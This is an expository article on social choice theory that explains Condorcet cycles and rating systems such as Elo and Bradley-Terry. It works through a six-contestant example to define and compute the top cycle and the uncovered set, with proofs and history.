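# The Top Cycle and the Uncovered Set: Choosing and Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons

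## Why can pairwise comparisons fail to produce a ranking?

The top cycle and the uncovered set are two rules for choosing a leading group from alternatives compared in pairs. Both come from social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences combine into group decisions, but they apply equally well to sports results and comparisons between AI models. They address a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political philosopher, described in 1785. When voters compare candidates in pairs, majority preferences can form a cycle in which, for example, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No ranking of the candidates then agrees with every majority preference.

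### From votes and games to a tournament

Pairwise comparisons can come from voters ranking candidates on a ballot, players meeting over a season, or a judge picking the better of two AI models' answers. Each kind of data can be reduced to a list of who beats whom, called the *majority relation*. With ballots, X beats Y if more voters rank X above Y than Y above X, and with games, X beats Y if X won more of their meetings. The candidates, players, policies or AI models being compared are called the *alternatives*.

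Boiling down loses something. A 51–49 win and a 99–1 win become the same entry.

If no two alternatives tie, the majority relation is a *tournament*, meaning that for every pair of alternatives, exactly one beats the other. An odd number of voters with strict rankings guarantees this. Mathematicians draw a tournament as a set of points, with an arrow between each pair from the winner to the loser. The closest equivalent in sport is a league in which everyone plays everyone, not a knockout competition.

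A *chain of wins* leads from X to Z if X beats Y and Y beats Z, or if a longer series of wins connects them in the same way. A *cycle* is a chain that ends where it started. A tournament is *transitive* if, whenever X beats Y and Y beats Z, X also beats Z. A *Condorcet winner* is an alternative that beats every other one.

A ranking agrees with a tournament if each alternative beats every alternative ranked below it. Such a ranking exists exactly when the tournament has no cycle. If there is a cycle, any ranking must place one of its members above the others, but one of those others beats it. If there is no cycle, we can start at any alternative and keep moving to one that beats it. We never return to an earlier alternative, so we must end at one that no other beats, a Condorcet winner. We rank it first, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

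To check whether pairwise comparisons produce a ranking, it is enough to look for cycles of three. If transitivity fails, there are alternatives X, Y and Z such that X beats Y and Y beats Z, but X does not beat Z. Every pair has a winner, so Z beats X, completing the cycle.

### Condorcet's paradox

Three voters and three candidates are enough to produce one. Call the candidates P, Q and R.

- Voter 1 prefers P to Q and Q to R.
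- Voter 2 prefers Q to R and R to P.
- Voter 3 prefers R to P and P to Q.

Each voter has a consistent ranking, but voters 1 and 3 prefer P to Q, voters 1 and 2 prefer Q to R, and voters 2 and 3 prefer R to P. Whichever candidate wins, two of the three voters would have preferred one particular rival.

Condorcet's own first example, given in translation in Barnett's *The French Connection*, had 60 voters. With his candidates relabelled to match, P had 23 first places, Q had 19 and R had 18. P beat Q by 33 to 27, Q beat R by 42 to 18, and R beat P by 35 to 25. He did not think this ruled out the method of pairwise votes. For such cases, he advised accepting the majority verdicts from largest to smallest until they settled the outcome. Here that means accepting Q over R and then R over P, which elects Q, although P had the most first places. This remedy needs the size of each majority, which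 the majority relation leaves out.

He also counted how many patterns of verdicts are free of contradiction and so correspond to a ranking. For four candidates, 24 of the 64 possible patterns do. For five, 120 of 1,024 do. The same arithmetic for six gives 720 of 32,768, about 2%. These fractions are not the probabilities of getting a ranking from a vote, because voters do not choose patterns at random.

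### Any pattern of wins can arise

McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that for any pattern of wins, some group of voters, each with an ordinary ranking, produces exactly that pattern by majority vote. Majority votes can therefore produce cycles of any kind or size.

The proof, as given in Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein's handbook chapter *Tournament Solutions*, adds two voters for each pair. If X is supposed to beat Y, one voter ranks X first, Y second, and everyone else after them in some order. The other ranks everyone else first, in the reverse of that order, then X, then Y. Both voters prefer X to Y, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes cancel out in all the other contests. Once every pair has its two voters, every contest comes out as planned, by a margin of two votes.

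With six alternatives there are 15 pairs, so the recipe needs 30 voters and every contest ends 16–14. A 31st voter could not overturn any of them. In general the recipe needs at most m(m − 1) voters for m alternatives. Later work by Stearns and by Erdős and Moser reduced this to the order of m/log m. The number still grows with m, so a committee of fixed size cannot produce every pattern once there are enough alternatives.

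McGarvey's voters are contrived, and his theorem doesn't show how often real voters behave like this. In political elections they seem to do so rarely. *BallotRank* (2026), a paper on a new voting method, found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. The share was lower, 73.62%, in 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, where the voters may be anything from a handful of friends to a large club. The share of elections without a Condorcet winner is not the same as the share with cycles. A poll can lack a Condorcet winner because of a tied pair, without any cycle, and a poll with a Condorcet winner can still have a cycle lower down, which settles first place but not the rest of the ranking.

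### Six contestants

In the tournament below, each of the six contestants, A to F, has met every other. The last column is the *Copeland score*, the number of opponents a contestant beats.

| Contestant | Beats | Loses to | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, E, F | D | 4 |
| B | C, D, F | A, E | 3 |
| C | D, E, F | A, B | 3 |
| D | A, E, F | B, C | 3 |
| E | B, F | A, C, D | 2 |
| F | nobody | A, B, C, D, E | 0 |

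Nobody won all five games, so there is no Condorcet winner. A comes closest, with one loss, to D.

No ranking fits all the results either. A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A, so any ranking of the six contradicts at least one of those results. B, C and E form a second cycle, in which B beats C, C beats E, and E beats B. The two cycles have no game in common, so any ranking contradicts at least two results. The alphabetical order A, B, C, D, E, F contradicts only two, D's win over A and E's win over B.

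The ranking contradicts only two of the fifteen results, but one of them is D's win over A, the only game that first-place A lost. Any explanation for ranking A above D must therefore override the result of the game between them.

### What scores do with a cycle

Most published rankings come from giving each contestant a number and sorting. Sorting numbers always produces an order, cycle or no cycle.

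The Copeland score is the simplest such number. It ranks A first, then B, C and D tied, then E, then F. That order contradicts D's win over A and E's win over B. It also ties B, C and D even though B beat both C and D, and C beat D.

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, gives each player *i* a rating *r*<sub>i</sub> and predicts that *i* beats *j* with probability σ(*r*<sub>i</sub> − *r*<sub>j</sub>), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns a rating gap into a number between 0 and 1. After a game, the winner gains η(1 − p) points and the loser drops the same amount, where p is the predicted probability of that win and η is a fixed step size. An upset therefore changes the ratings more than an expected win does.

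The Bradley-Terry model uses the same curve as Elo, written differently. Each contestant has a positive strength π, and *i* beats *j* with probability π<sub>i</sub>/(π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>); taking r = log π gives back the Elo formula. Elo updates game by game, while a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results together to find the strengths that make them most probable. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Arena, a site that ranks AI models from users' votes, now also uses it to produce its leaderboard, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

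Neither model can represent a cycle. If A's rating exceeds B's and B's exceeds D's, then A's exceeds D's, so the formula makes A the favourite against D. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) criticizes using Bradley-Terry to model people's preferences between AI-written responses for the same reason.

When the data contain a cycle, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry strengths still make each contestant's expected number of wins equal the number it actually won. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) attributes this result to earlier work. If everyone has played everyone equally often, the strengths therefore rank contestants by total wins. In the six-contestant example, F lost every game, so its best-fitting strength is zero, which is minus infinity on the rating scale. When the model is fitted to the other five, B, C and D share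 one strength. If that strength is set to 1, A's is about 2.49 and E's is about 0.40, which gives the Copeland order again. The model makes A a 71% favourite over D and B a 71% favourite over E, although D beat A and E beat B.

A single win by D over A is consistent with ratings that gave D a 29% chance, because upsets happen. The same may well be true of the upsets in much sports data. But if D beats A in 70 meetings out of 100, there is a real pattern, and no choice of strengths can make D the favourite against A while keeping A ahead of B and B ahead of D.

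If all three results in the cycle through A, B and D are reversed, so that B beats A, D beats B and A beats D, everybody's win total stays the same. Every Bradley-Terry strength therefore stays the same too, even though three of the fifteen results have changed.

Perhaps more worryingly, Elo ratings also depend on the schedule. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) studies the long-run Elo rating, the point at which ratings stop drifting on average. For a fixed schedule there is exactly one such point, provided the schedule links all the players, directly or through others. But unless the true win probabilities fit the Elo formula, different schedules lead to different long-run ratings. For an illustration suggested by the paper's proof, let P beat Q, Q beat R and R beat P, each 75% of the time. If only P–Q and Q–R games take place, P settles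 at the top and R at the bottom, and the formula gives P a 90% chance against R, when the true figure is 25%. If only Q–R and R–P games take place, Q is top and P is last, although the win probabilities are the same.

Elo can also misrank players when their results contain no cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives an example with three players. Player 1 narrowly beats both others, say 55% of the time, and player 2 easily beats player 3, say 95% of the time. If each pair plays the same number of games, player 2 wins more games than player 1 and so gets the higher rating, although player 1 is favoured against both others and is therefore the Condorcet winner.

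### Choosing a group instead of an order

If the results do not support an order, one can still choose a set of contestants. A *tournament solution* is a rule that chooses a nonempty set of contestants from every tournament and does not depend on their names, so relabelling the contestants changes only the labels in the chosen set. Choosing the contestants with the highest Copeland score is one such rule, and in the example it chooses A alone.

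That condition on names already explains why the answer has to be a set. Suppose there are only three alternatives, and P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P. Renaming P as Q, Q as R and R as P leaves the tournament unchanged, so a rule that chooses P must also choose Q and, by the same reasoning, R. As Brandt and colleagues point out, every tournament solution has to choose all three. To name a single winner here, a rule would need something from outside the tournament, such as the size of the majorities, seniority or a coin toss.

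The definition alone is very permissive. The rule that always chooses everybody satisfies it, and Brandt and colleagues do not even require a rule to choose only the Condorcet winner when there is one. A useful rule has to exclude somebody, and there has to be a good reason for the exclusion.

Here a set has an advantage over an ordering. An ordering of six contestants ranks all fifteen pairs, and in the example it gets at least two of them wrong. Placing A, B, C, D and E above F relies on only five results, all of which went that way. The results do not settle which of the five is best, so the set leaves that open, and someone with one prize to award must still choose among them.

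The top cycle is the smallest group whose members each beat every alternative outside it. In the example, it contains A, B, C, D and E. An alternative is in the uncovered set if, for every other alternative, it either beats that alternative or beats something that does. In the example, the uncovered set is A, B, C and D.

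## What is the top cycle, and how is it found?

A *dominant set* is a group of alternatives whose members all beat everyone outside it, and the top cycle is the smallest such set. In the six-contestant example, the top cycle is {A, B, C, D, E}, whose members all beat F. The only other dominant set is the whole field, which counts because it has no outsiders. The set {A, B, C, D} is not dominant because E beat B.

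The top cycle has two other equivalent definitions. It is the set of alternatives that reach every other alternative through some chain of wins. It is also the set of maximal elements of the *transitive closure* of the results, a relation that holds between X and Y whenever a chain of wins leads from X to Y. The top cycle matters because of its dominance, and chains of wins make it easy to compute.

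### Why there is exactly one

A tournament has only one smallest dominant set because, of any two dominant sets, one contains the other. Brandt and Lederer (2021) prove this in a footnote to *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*. Suppose S and T are dominant and neither contains the other. Then some alternative x is in S but not in T, and some y is in T but not in S. Now x beats y because S is dominant, and y beats x because T is dominant, which is a contradiction.

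The set of all alternatives is always dominant, so every tournament has at least one dominant set. Because there are finitely many alternatives, there is a smallest dominant set, which is the top cycle.

### Chains of wins

Every alternative x in the top cycle reaches every other alternative by a chain of wins. To prove this, let R contain x and everything x reaches, and suppose some alternatives are outside R. No member of R beats an alternative outside R, since x would then reach that alternative too. So every alternative outside R beats every member of R, which makes the alternatives outside R a dominant set. The top cycle lies inside every dominant set, so x would have to be outside R, which contradicts the definition of R.

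An alternative outside the top cycle cannot reach a member through a chain in which each alternative beats the next, because somewhere on the chain an outsider would have to beat a member, and none does.

The top cycle can also be defined as the set of maximal alternatives under the transitive closure. An alternative is maximal if it reaches every alternative that reaches it. Members of the top cycle are maximal because they reach everyone. An outsider is not, because every member beats it and it reaches no member. Brandt, in *Tournament Solutions and their Applications to Multiagent Decision-Making*, credits this definition to a 1977 paper by Rajat Deb. In the example, A beat E, but E beat B, B beat D and D beat A, so A and E reach each other and the closure ranks them equally. In the same way, it ranks all of A to E equally, with F below them.

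If the top cycle has three or more members, a single cycle runs through all of them. In the example, A beat C, C beat E, E beat B, B beat D, and D beat A. Berchenko and Liu (2026), in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture*, derive this result from a theorem that Camion published in 1959. To prove it, take the longest cycle among the members and suppose it misses some of them.

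- If a missing member v beats part of the cycle and loses to part of it, then somewhere on the cycle an alternative that beats v comes just before one that loses to v. Putting v between them makes a longer cycle.
- Otherwise every missing member either beats the whole cycle or loses to all of it. Since all members reach one another, both kinds must exist, and some w that loses to the cycle must beat some u that beats the cycle. Then w and u fit together between any two neighbours on the cycle, which again makes it longer.

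Either way the cycle was not the longest after all.

### One member, or at least three

The top cycle has one member exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. If it has a single member, that member beats everyone else and is therefore a Condorcet winner. Conversely, a Condorcet winner is a dominant set by itself, and no nonempty set is smaller, so that set is the top cycle.

The top cycle can never have exactly two members. One of them would beat the other as well as every outsider, so it would be a Condorcet winner and the top cycle would contain only that alternative.

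The top cycle can have any size from three upwards, even with only three voters. Berchenko and Liu split the candidates into three blocks, which take the places of P, Q and R in Condorcet's paradox, and all three voters rank the candidates within each block in the same order. Majorities then prefer every candidate in P's block to every candidate in Q's, every candidate in Q's to every candidate in R's, and every candidate in R's to every candidate in P's. A single cycle therefore includes all the candidates, however many there are. If at least one block has two members, the cycle includes at least one candidate whom all three voters rank below some other candidate.

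### Members always outscore outsiders

Suppose a tournament has n alternatives and the top cycle has k members. Each member beats all n − k outsiders, so its Copeland score is at least n − k. An outsider can beat only other outsiders, so its score is at most n − k − 1. Every member therefore has a higher score than every outsider, so the Copeland winners always belong to the top cycle. The same argument holds for every dominant set, because it uses only the fact that each member beats every outsider.

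The scores alone determine the top cycle. Any k alternatives play k(k − 1)/2 games among themselves, and each of those games gives the group one win. The group's total score is that number plus its wins over the other n − k alternatives, which number at most k(n − k). The total reaches its maximum exactly when the group is dominant. One can therefore find the top cycle by sorting the alternatives from highest to lowest score and adding up the scores until the total first equals k(k − 1)/2 + k(n − k), where k is the number of alternatives counted so far.

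In the example the sorted scores are 4, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 0.

| Contestants counted | Total score | Total a dominant set needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 13 | 14 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 |

The totals first agree at five contestants, so the top cycle is {A, B, C, D, E}.

A slightly awkward consequence is that reversing the cycle through A, B and D leaves the top cycle unchanged, like a Bradley-Terry fit, because nobody's Copeland score changes.

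### Finding it by adding whoever beats a member

The usual procedure, given in Brandt's slides, does not need the totals. It starts with the Copeland winners, adds every alternative that beats a member of the group, and repeats this step until no alternative outside the group beats one inside it.

| Group so far | Outsiders who beat a member |
|---|---|
| A | D, who beat A |
| A, D | B and C, who beat D |
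| A, B, C, D | E, who beat B |
| A, B, C, D, E | none |

The procedure starts with alternatives that are certain to be in the top cycle and adds any alternative that beats one already in the group. Only members of the top cycle can beat other members, so it never adds an outsider. When it stops, every alternative in the group beats every alternative outside it, which makes the group dominant. The top cycle is the smallest dominant set, so the group must be the whole top cycle.

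The running time grows linearly with the number of results (4,950 for 100 alternatives), because the procedure looks up who beat a given alternative only once, when that alternative joins. The Copeland scores supply a starting alternative that is certain to be in the top cycle. Starting from F instead would bring in the whole field, since everyone beat F. Without such a starting point, Brandt notes, one can run the procedure from every alternative and keep the smallest group, but the work then grows with the cube of the number of alternatives instead of the square.

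### Strongly connected components

A second method, which programmers may already have available, uses *strongly connected components*. A strongly connected component of a tournament is a group whose members all reach one another and which no other alternative could join. All the games between two components go the same way, because if each had a win over the other, chains would run in both directions and the two would be one component. For the same reason, components cannot beat one another in a circle, so they can be ranked from first to last, and the first is the top cycle. In the example, the components are {A, B, C, D, E} and {F}.

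Brandt and colleagues mention two standard linear-time algorithms for finding components, Kosaraju-Sharir and Tarjan. Kosaraju-Sharir is similar to the Copeland procedure, but finds a starting member of the top cycle differently. It first follows wins from winner to loser, backing out of each alternative when there are no new ones to visit from it. The alternative it leaves last always belongs to the top cycle. It then follows results backwards from that alternative, from loser to winner, and the first group it collects is the top cycle. Both algorithms do more work than finding the top cycle requires, but they also divide the remaining alternatives into components.

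### Who wanted it, and for what

Brandt and Lederer remark that people have reinvented the top cycle several times, and they list the names Good set, Smith set, weak closure maximality (from Amartya Sen, in 1977) and GETCHA. The economist Benjamin Ward described the set earlier, in 1961, while analysing majority decisions made one after another.

The statistician I. J. Good wanted a definition that always gives one answer. In *A note on condorcet sets* (Good 1971), the alternatives are political platforms that voters compare by majority. C. J. Goetz had suggested in conversation looking at groups whose members all beat every platform outside the group, and had called such a group a Condorcet set. Good saw that a tournament can have several such sets. He tried also requiring each member to beat at least one other member and lose to at least one other, but this still did not give a unique group.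 For example, if the field consists of two cycles of three and every platform in the first beats every platform in the second, both the first cycle and the whole field meet the conditions. So he required that no part of the group beat all the rest of it, and kept Goetz's name for the result.

Good's proof that there cannot be two Condorcet sets is sound, but his proof that there is always one has a gap. It removes platforms one at a time, each of which beats no remaining platform, until a Condorcet set is left. But in his own example of two stacked cycles, every platform beats at least one other, so the removal cannot begin. The theorem is still true, and the argument from nested sets proves it.

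The top cycle's most familiar name, the Smith set, comes from Smith (1973), *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, a paper on runoffs and point systems, in which candidates earn points for their places on each ballot. John H. Smith, a mathematician, wanted procedures that work for electorates of every size. For instance, if two groups of voters each prefer A to B, he wanted the combined group to prefer A to B as well. He considered a condition that puts every member of a dominant set above every outsider, but he did not single out the smallest such set. Peter Fishburn did so in 1977 and named the condition after him. The modern *Smith criterion*, as *Split Cycle* (2020) states it, requires a voting method to choose its winners from the smallest dominant set.

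Thomas Schwartz, a philosopher by training, approached the subject through the theory of rational choice. Kenneth Arrow had proved that several reasonable-looking conditions on collective decisions contradict one another. In *On the possibility of rational policy evaluation*, Schwartz (1970) blamed the condition of Collective Rationality, Arrow's version of the traditional view that to choose rationally is to choose what is best. When preferences run in a circle, there may be no best alternative, and Schwartz wanted a standard that would still apply, for individuals as well as groups. *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set* (2026) traces the resulting set, now called the *Schwartz set*, to a 1972 paper of his and describes it as an interpretation of maximization for cyclical preferences. The Schwartz set is the same as the top cycle unless some alternatives tie.

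Schwartz's 1986 book *The Logic of Collective Choice* covers both sets under his own names. He calls the top cycle GETCHA, for "generalized top-choice assumption", and the Schwartz set GOCHA, for "generalized optimal choice axiom". In *Cycles and Social Choice* (2018), he denies that cycles are "puzzles or maladies" and treats them as a source of knowledge about how collective choices work.

### When nearly everyone belongs

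The main weakness of the top cycle is that one long cycle can include almost the entire field, as the example shows on a small scale. Without F, whom everybody beat, the example is a five-alternative tournament that Brandt and colleagues use as an illustration. In it, E has one win, over B, and three losses, yet belongs to the top cycle. One win is the fewest a member can have, unless there is only one alternative, because a contestant with no wins cannot reach any other.

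This gets worse with more players. If 100 players are numbered from 1 to 100 and the lower number wins every game, player 1 is the Condorcet winner and the only member of the top cycle. But if one of the 4,950 results changes, so that player 100 beats player 1, the top cycle grows to include all 100 players, because 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and so on down to 100, who beats 1.

In another example, the lower-numbered player wins every match except those between players with consecutive numbers, which the higher-numbered player wins. Only 2% of the results go against the numbering. Player 100 beat only player 99, who beat only player 98. All 100 players are again in the top cycle, but player 100's shortest chain to player 1 is 99 wins long, while player 1 beat player 100 directly. That chain seems a weak reason to give player 100 the prize.

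Fields like these are contrived, but Berchenko and Liu prove that large top cycles are typical when voters rank many candidates at random. Real elections usually have a Condorcet winner, who is then the only member of the top cycle.

A large top cycle can be defended, because any smaller group would contain somebody who lost to a player outside it. *The Condorcet set*, a paper on majority voting over connected propositions, also describes a sense in which every member has a case for first place. Call a ranking admissible if no other ranking agrees with all the results it agrees with and at least one more. The top cycle consists of exactly the alternatives that come first in some admissible ranking.

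E comes first in the ranking E, B, D, A, C, F. This ranking is admissible because each contestant beat the next, so any other order must contradict at least one of those results. But admissibility is a weak requirement, since this ranking contradicts five of the fifteen results and the alphabetical order contradicts only two.

E's case looks weaker still beside A's. E beat only B and F. A beat both of them, and beat E as well.

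## What is the uncovered set, and how is it found?

The records of A and E show an example of *covering*. An alternative X covers Y if X beats Y and also beats every alternative that Y beats. The uncovered set consists of the alternatives that no other alternative covers.

A covers E, since it beat E and both of the contestants that E beat. F beat nobody, so all five of the others cover it. These are the only covering relations among the six contestants. For instance, A beat B but does not cover it, because B beat D and A did not. The uncovered set is therefore {A, B, C, D}.

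The top cycle includes E because a chain of three wins connects it to A, but E won only one of them. Still, E's exclusion from the uncovered set depends on a single result. If E had beaten D, it would have had a win that A lacks, and no contestant would have covered it.

In a tournament, the definition doesn't need to require that X beats Y. If X beats everyone that Y beats, then Y cannot beat X, because X would then have to beat itself. Equivalently, X covers Y exactly when everyone who beats X also beats Y. For example, A covers E because only D beat A, and D also beat E. These versions of the definition are not equivalent when ties are possible, and Miller (2006) lists ten of them in *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation*. Duggan (2011) notes in *Uncovered Sets* that they are all equivalent without ties.

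### Why somebody is always uncovered

Covering is transitive, although beating is not. Suppose X covers Y and Y covers Z. Then X beats everyone that Y beats, and Y beats everyone that Z beats, so X beats everyone that Z beats. Y also beats Z, so X beats Z too. Hence X covers Z.

Covering therefore never runs in a circle, since an alternative on the circle would cover itself and so beat itself. If we start at any covered alternative and keep moving to one that covers it, we must eventually stop at an uncovered alternative. By transitivity, this alternative also covers the one where we started, so every alternative outside the uncovered set is covered by one inside it. In the example, E covers F and A covers E, so A covers F.

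Covering is transitive, but it leaves most pairs unranked. In the example, it ranks six of the fifteen pairs: A above E, and each of the other five above F. The top cycle already ranked those five above F, so the uncovered set's only advantage here comes from ranking A above E.

### At most two wins

An alternative is uncovered exactly when, for every other alternative, it either beats that alternative or beats something that beats it.

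- If X beats Y, then X reaches Y in one win, and Y does not cover X.
- If Y beats X, but X beats some Z that beats Y, then X reaches Y in two wins. Y does not cover X, because X has a win over Z that Y lacks.
- If Y beats X and there is no such Z, then X cannot reach Y in two wins. Everyone that X beats must also lose to Y, so Y covers X.

So Y covers X in exactly the cases where X needs more than two wins to reach Y, or cannot reach Y at all.

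| Contestant | Reaches directly | Reaches through one other | Out of reach in two wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, E, F | D (through B or C) | nobody |
| B | C, D, F | A (through D), E (through C or D) | nobody |
| C | D, E, F | A (through D), B (through E) | nobody |
| D | A, E, F | B (through A or E), C (through A) | nobody |
| E | B, F | C and D (both through B) | A |
| F | nobody | nobody | A, B, C, D, E |

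The theorem shows at once that the uncovered set lies inside the top cycle, whose members may use chains of any length.

Copeland winners are always uncovered. If Y covers X, then Y beats X and everything X beats, so Y has a higher score than X. No alternative has a higher score than a Copeland winner, so none covers it.

But the rest of the uncovered set, unlike the top cycle, cannot be determined from scores alone. If we reverse the cycle through A, B and D, so that B beats A, D beats B and A beats D, the scores and the top cycle stay the same. But A now beats C as well as D, E and F, the three that C beats. So A covers C, D covers E, and the uncovered set shrinks to {A, B, D}. C drops out even though it has three wins, as many as B and D each have.

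Like the top cycle, the uncovered set never has exactly two members. This follows from a theorem by J. W. Moon, which *Kings in Tournaments* recounts: any alternative that loses at least once loses to an uncovered one. If an alternative V has at least one loss, the alternatives that beat V form a smaller tournament. Some alternative K is uncovered in that tournament, so K reaches all the others in it within two wins. K also beats V, and V beats every alternative outside the smaller tournament, so K reaches those in two wins through V. K is therefore uncovered in the full tournament.

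If the uncovered set has several members, none of them beat everybody, because one that did would cover all the others. So each has lost to somebody and, by Moon's theorem, to another member. Two members cannot each have lost to the other, so there must be at least three. If there is only one member, nobody can have beaten it, so it is a Condorcet winner.

### Chickens, coalitions and committees

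The two-win idea is older than covering and came from biology. Landau (1953), in *On dominance relations and the structure of animal societies*, studied groups of animals in which one of each pair dominates the other, as when chickens peck each other. Landau proved that the animal that dominates the most others dominates each of the rest either directly or through one intermediary, which is the theorem about Copeland winners in another form. Maurer (1980), in *The King Chicken Theorems*, called any chicken with this reach a *king*, and graph theorists still use the term. The kings of a tournament are exactly its uncovered alternatives.

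The idea of covering goes back to Donald Gillies's 1959 work on cooperative games, in which groups of players can act together to secure an outcome. In Gillies's definition, as Duggan describes it, one outcome covers a second if it is preferred to the second and every outcome preferred to the first is also preferred to the second.

According to Moulin's *Choosing from a Tournament* (1986), Peter Fishburn and the political scientist Nicholas Miller independently introduced the uncovered set in 1977. Miller developed it in a 1980 article on majority voting, which later writers usually cite. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast used it in 1984 to study committees that vote on proposals in a fixed order. Brandt and colleagues credit Shepsle and Weingast with the two-win theorem, but Moulin credits them only with the name "two step principle" and attributes the theorem to Miller's 1977 article.

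### The ladder between the two sets

A *k-king* is an alternative that reaches every other through a chain of at most k wins. The 2-kings are the uncovered set. The top cycle allows chains of any length, but in a tournament with n alternatives a shortest chain never visits the same alternative twice and so has at most n − 1 wins. The (n − 1)-kings are therefore the top cycle. The k-kings are always contained in the (k + 1)-kings, because a chain of at most k wins is also a chain of at most k + 1. *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2020) treats the k-kings for each k from three upwards as a separate tournament solution.

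In the example, A, B, C and D are 2-kings. E is only a 3-king, because it needs a chain of three wins to reach A, though it reaches everyone else in fewer. F is not a k-king for any k.

As k increases, the set of k-kings grows at very different rates in the two fields of 100 players. In the field where the lower number wins except between neighbours, a player can climb only one place at a time, so player 10 needs a chain of nine wins to reach player 1. For every k from 2 to 99, the k-kings are players 1 to k + 1. The uncovered set, where k = 2, therefore has three members, and each increase in k adds one player until k = 99 gives the top cycle, which contains all 100.

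In the field where player 100's win over player 1 is the only upset, a limit of three wins (k = 3) excludes nobody. Player 50, for example, beats player 100, who beats player 1, who beats all the remaining players. A limit of two leaves only players 1, 2 and 100, so two is a less arbitrary place to stop than it may look. It is also the only limit above one that matches covering, which justifies each exclusion by the records of the excluded contestant and the one that covers it.

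### A test by matrix multiplication

The two-win theorem gives a way to compute the uncovered set. Let M be a square table with a row and a column for each alternative, where the entry in X's row and Y's column is 1 if X beats Y and 0 otherwise. Multiplying M by itself gives M², where the same entry counts the two-win chains from X to Y, that is, the alternatives that X beats and that beat Y. Let I be the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding I fills the diagonal entries, where each alternative is compared with itself. Then X is uncovered exactly when X's row of M² + M + I contains no zero.

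E's row of M² is the sum of the M rows of the contestants that E beat. B's row is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and F's row is all zeros.

| E's row | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| M² | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| I | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The zero under A means that E cannot reach A within two wins, so A covers E. In general, the column of a zero identifies the alternative that does the covering. The sums in C's row are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, and none is zero, so C is uncovered. Moulin's version of the test puts ones on the diagonal and then squares the table, which leaves zeros in the same places. Raising that table to the kth power instead finds the k-kings.

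Finding the uncovered set takes more steps than finding the top cycle, which takes a number of steps proportional to the number of results, roughly n². Ordinary matrix multiplication takes about n³ steps. Brandt and colleagues give a bound of order n<sup>2.38</sup>, but the multiplication methods behind it are too cumbersome for practical use. For 1,000 alternatives, there are about half a million results, and the ordinary method takes about a billion steps. A computer can do that in about a second, so the difference matters only when there are very many alternatives.

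Several shortcuts help. One can find the top cycle first and discard everyone else, because nobody outside it can be uncovered or link two members. Testing a single alternative takes only about n² steps, since E's row required only the rows of the contestants that E beat. Anyone who needs just one uncovered alternative can take a Copeland winner, though this still requires counting everyone's wins. *A King for Almost Everyone* (2026) studies how many results one must look up to find a king.

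### Covering as a mistake in a game

Pairwise comparisons define a game in which two players each secretly name an alternative. If one player's alternative beats the other's, that player wins a point and the opponent loses one. If they name the same alternative, nobody scores. When the alternatives are rock, paper and scissors, this is the familiar game. In politics, the players are two parties choosing platforms, and the majority relation determines which platform wins.

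One choice *weakly dominates* another if it never does worse, whatever the opponent names, and sometimes does better. Here is what a player gets from naming A or E in the running example.

| Opponent names | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for naming A | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Points for naming E | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

A does better against three of the opponent's choices and equally well against the rest. More generally, if X covers Y, then X weakly dominates Y. Naming X wins wherever naming Y wins, and does no worse where Y loses. If the opponent names Y, X wins and Y only draws. Conversely, if X weakly dominates Y, then X must beat everything that Y beats, so X covers Y. Miller notes that Richard McKelvey described covering this way in 1986, for two candidates competing for votes. *Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants* (2024) makes the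 same connection for kings.

A party that cares only about winning therefore never needs a covered platform. But a covered platform is only weakly dominated. If the opponent is certain to name B, E does as well as A, so choosing a covered platform is a mistake only when the party is unsure what its opponent will do.

### Applying the rule to its own output

In the game, naming B does at least as well as naming C unless the opponent names E, which beat B but lost to C. A sensible opponent would not name E, because naming A does at least as well as naming E, whatever the other player names. So there is no reason to name C instead of B.

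The uncovered set behaves the same way. C reaches B only through E, as the table of routes shows, and E is not in the uncovered set. Among A, B, C and D, C beats only D, while B beats C and D. So B covers C, and applying the rule a second time leaves {A, B, D}. These three form a cycle in which each reaches the others in at most two wins, so a third application changes nothing.

The top cycle never shrinks in this way. If part of it dominated the rest, that part would also beat everyone outside the top cycle, so it would be a smaller dominant set of the whole tournament.

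When an uncovered set has four members, finding the uncovered set again among those four always removes exactly one. Maurer proved that tournaments in which every alternative is a king exist for every size except two and four, so at least one of the four is removed. If only one remained, it would have to beat the other three, but every member of an uncovered set with more than one member loses to another member. An uncovered set can never have exactly two members, so three members remain.

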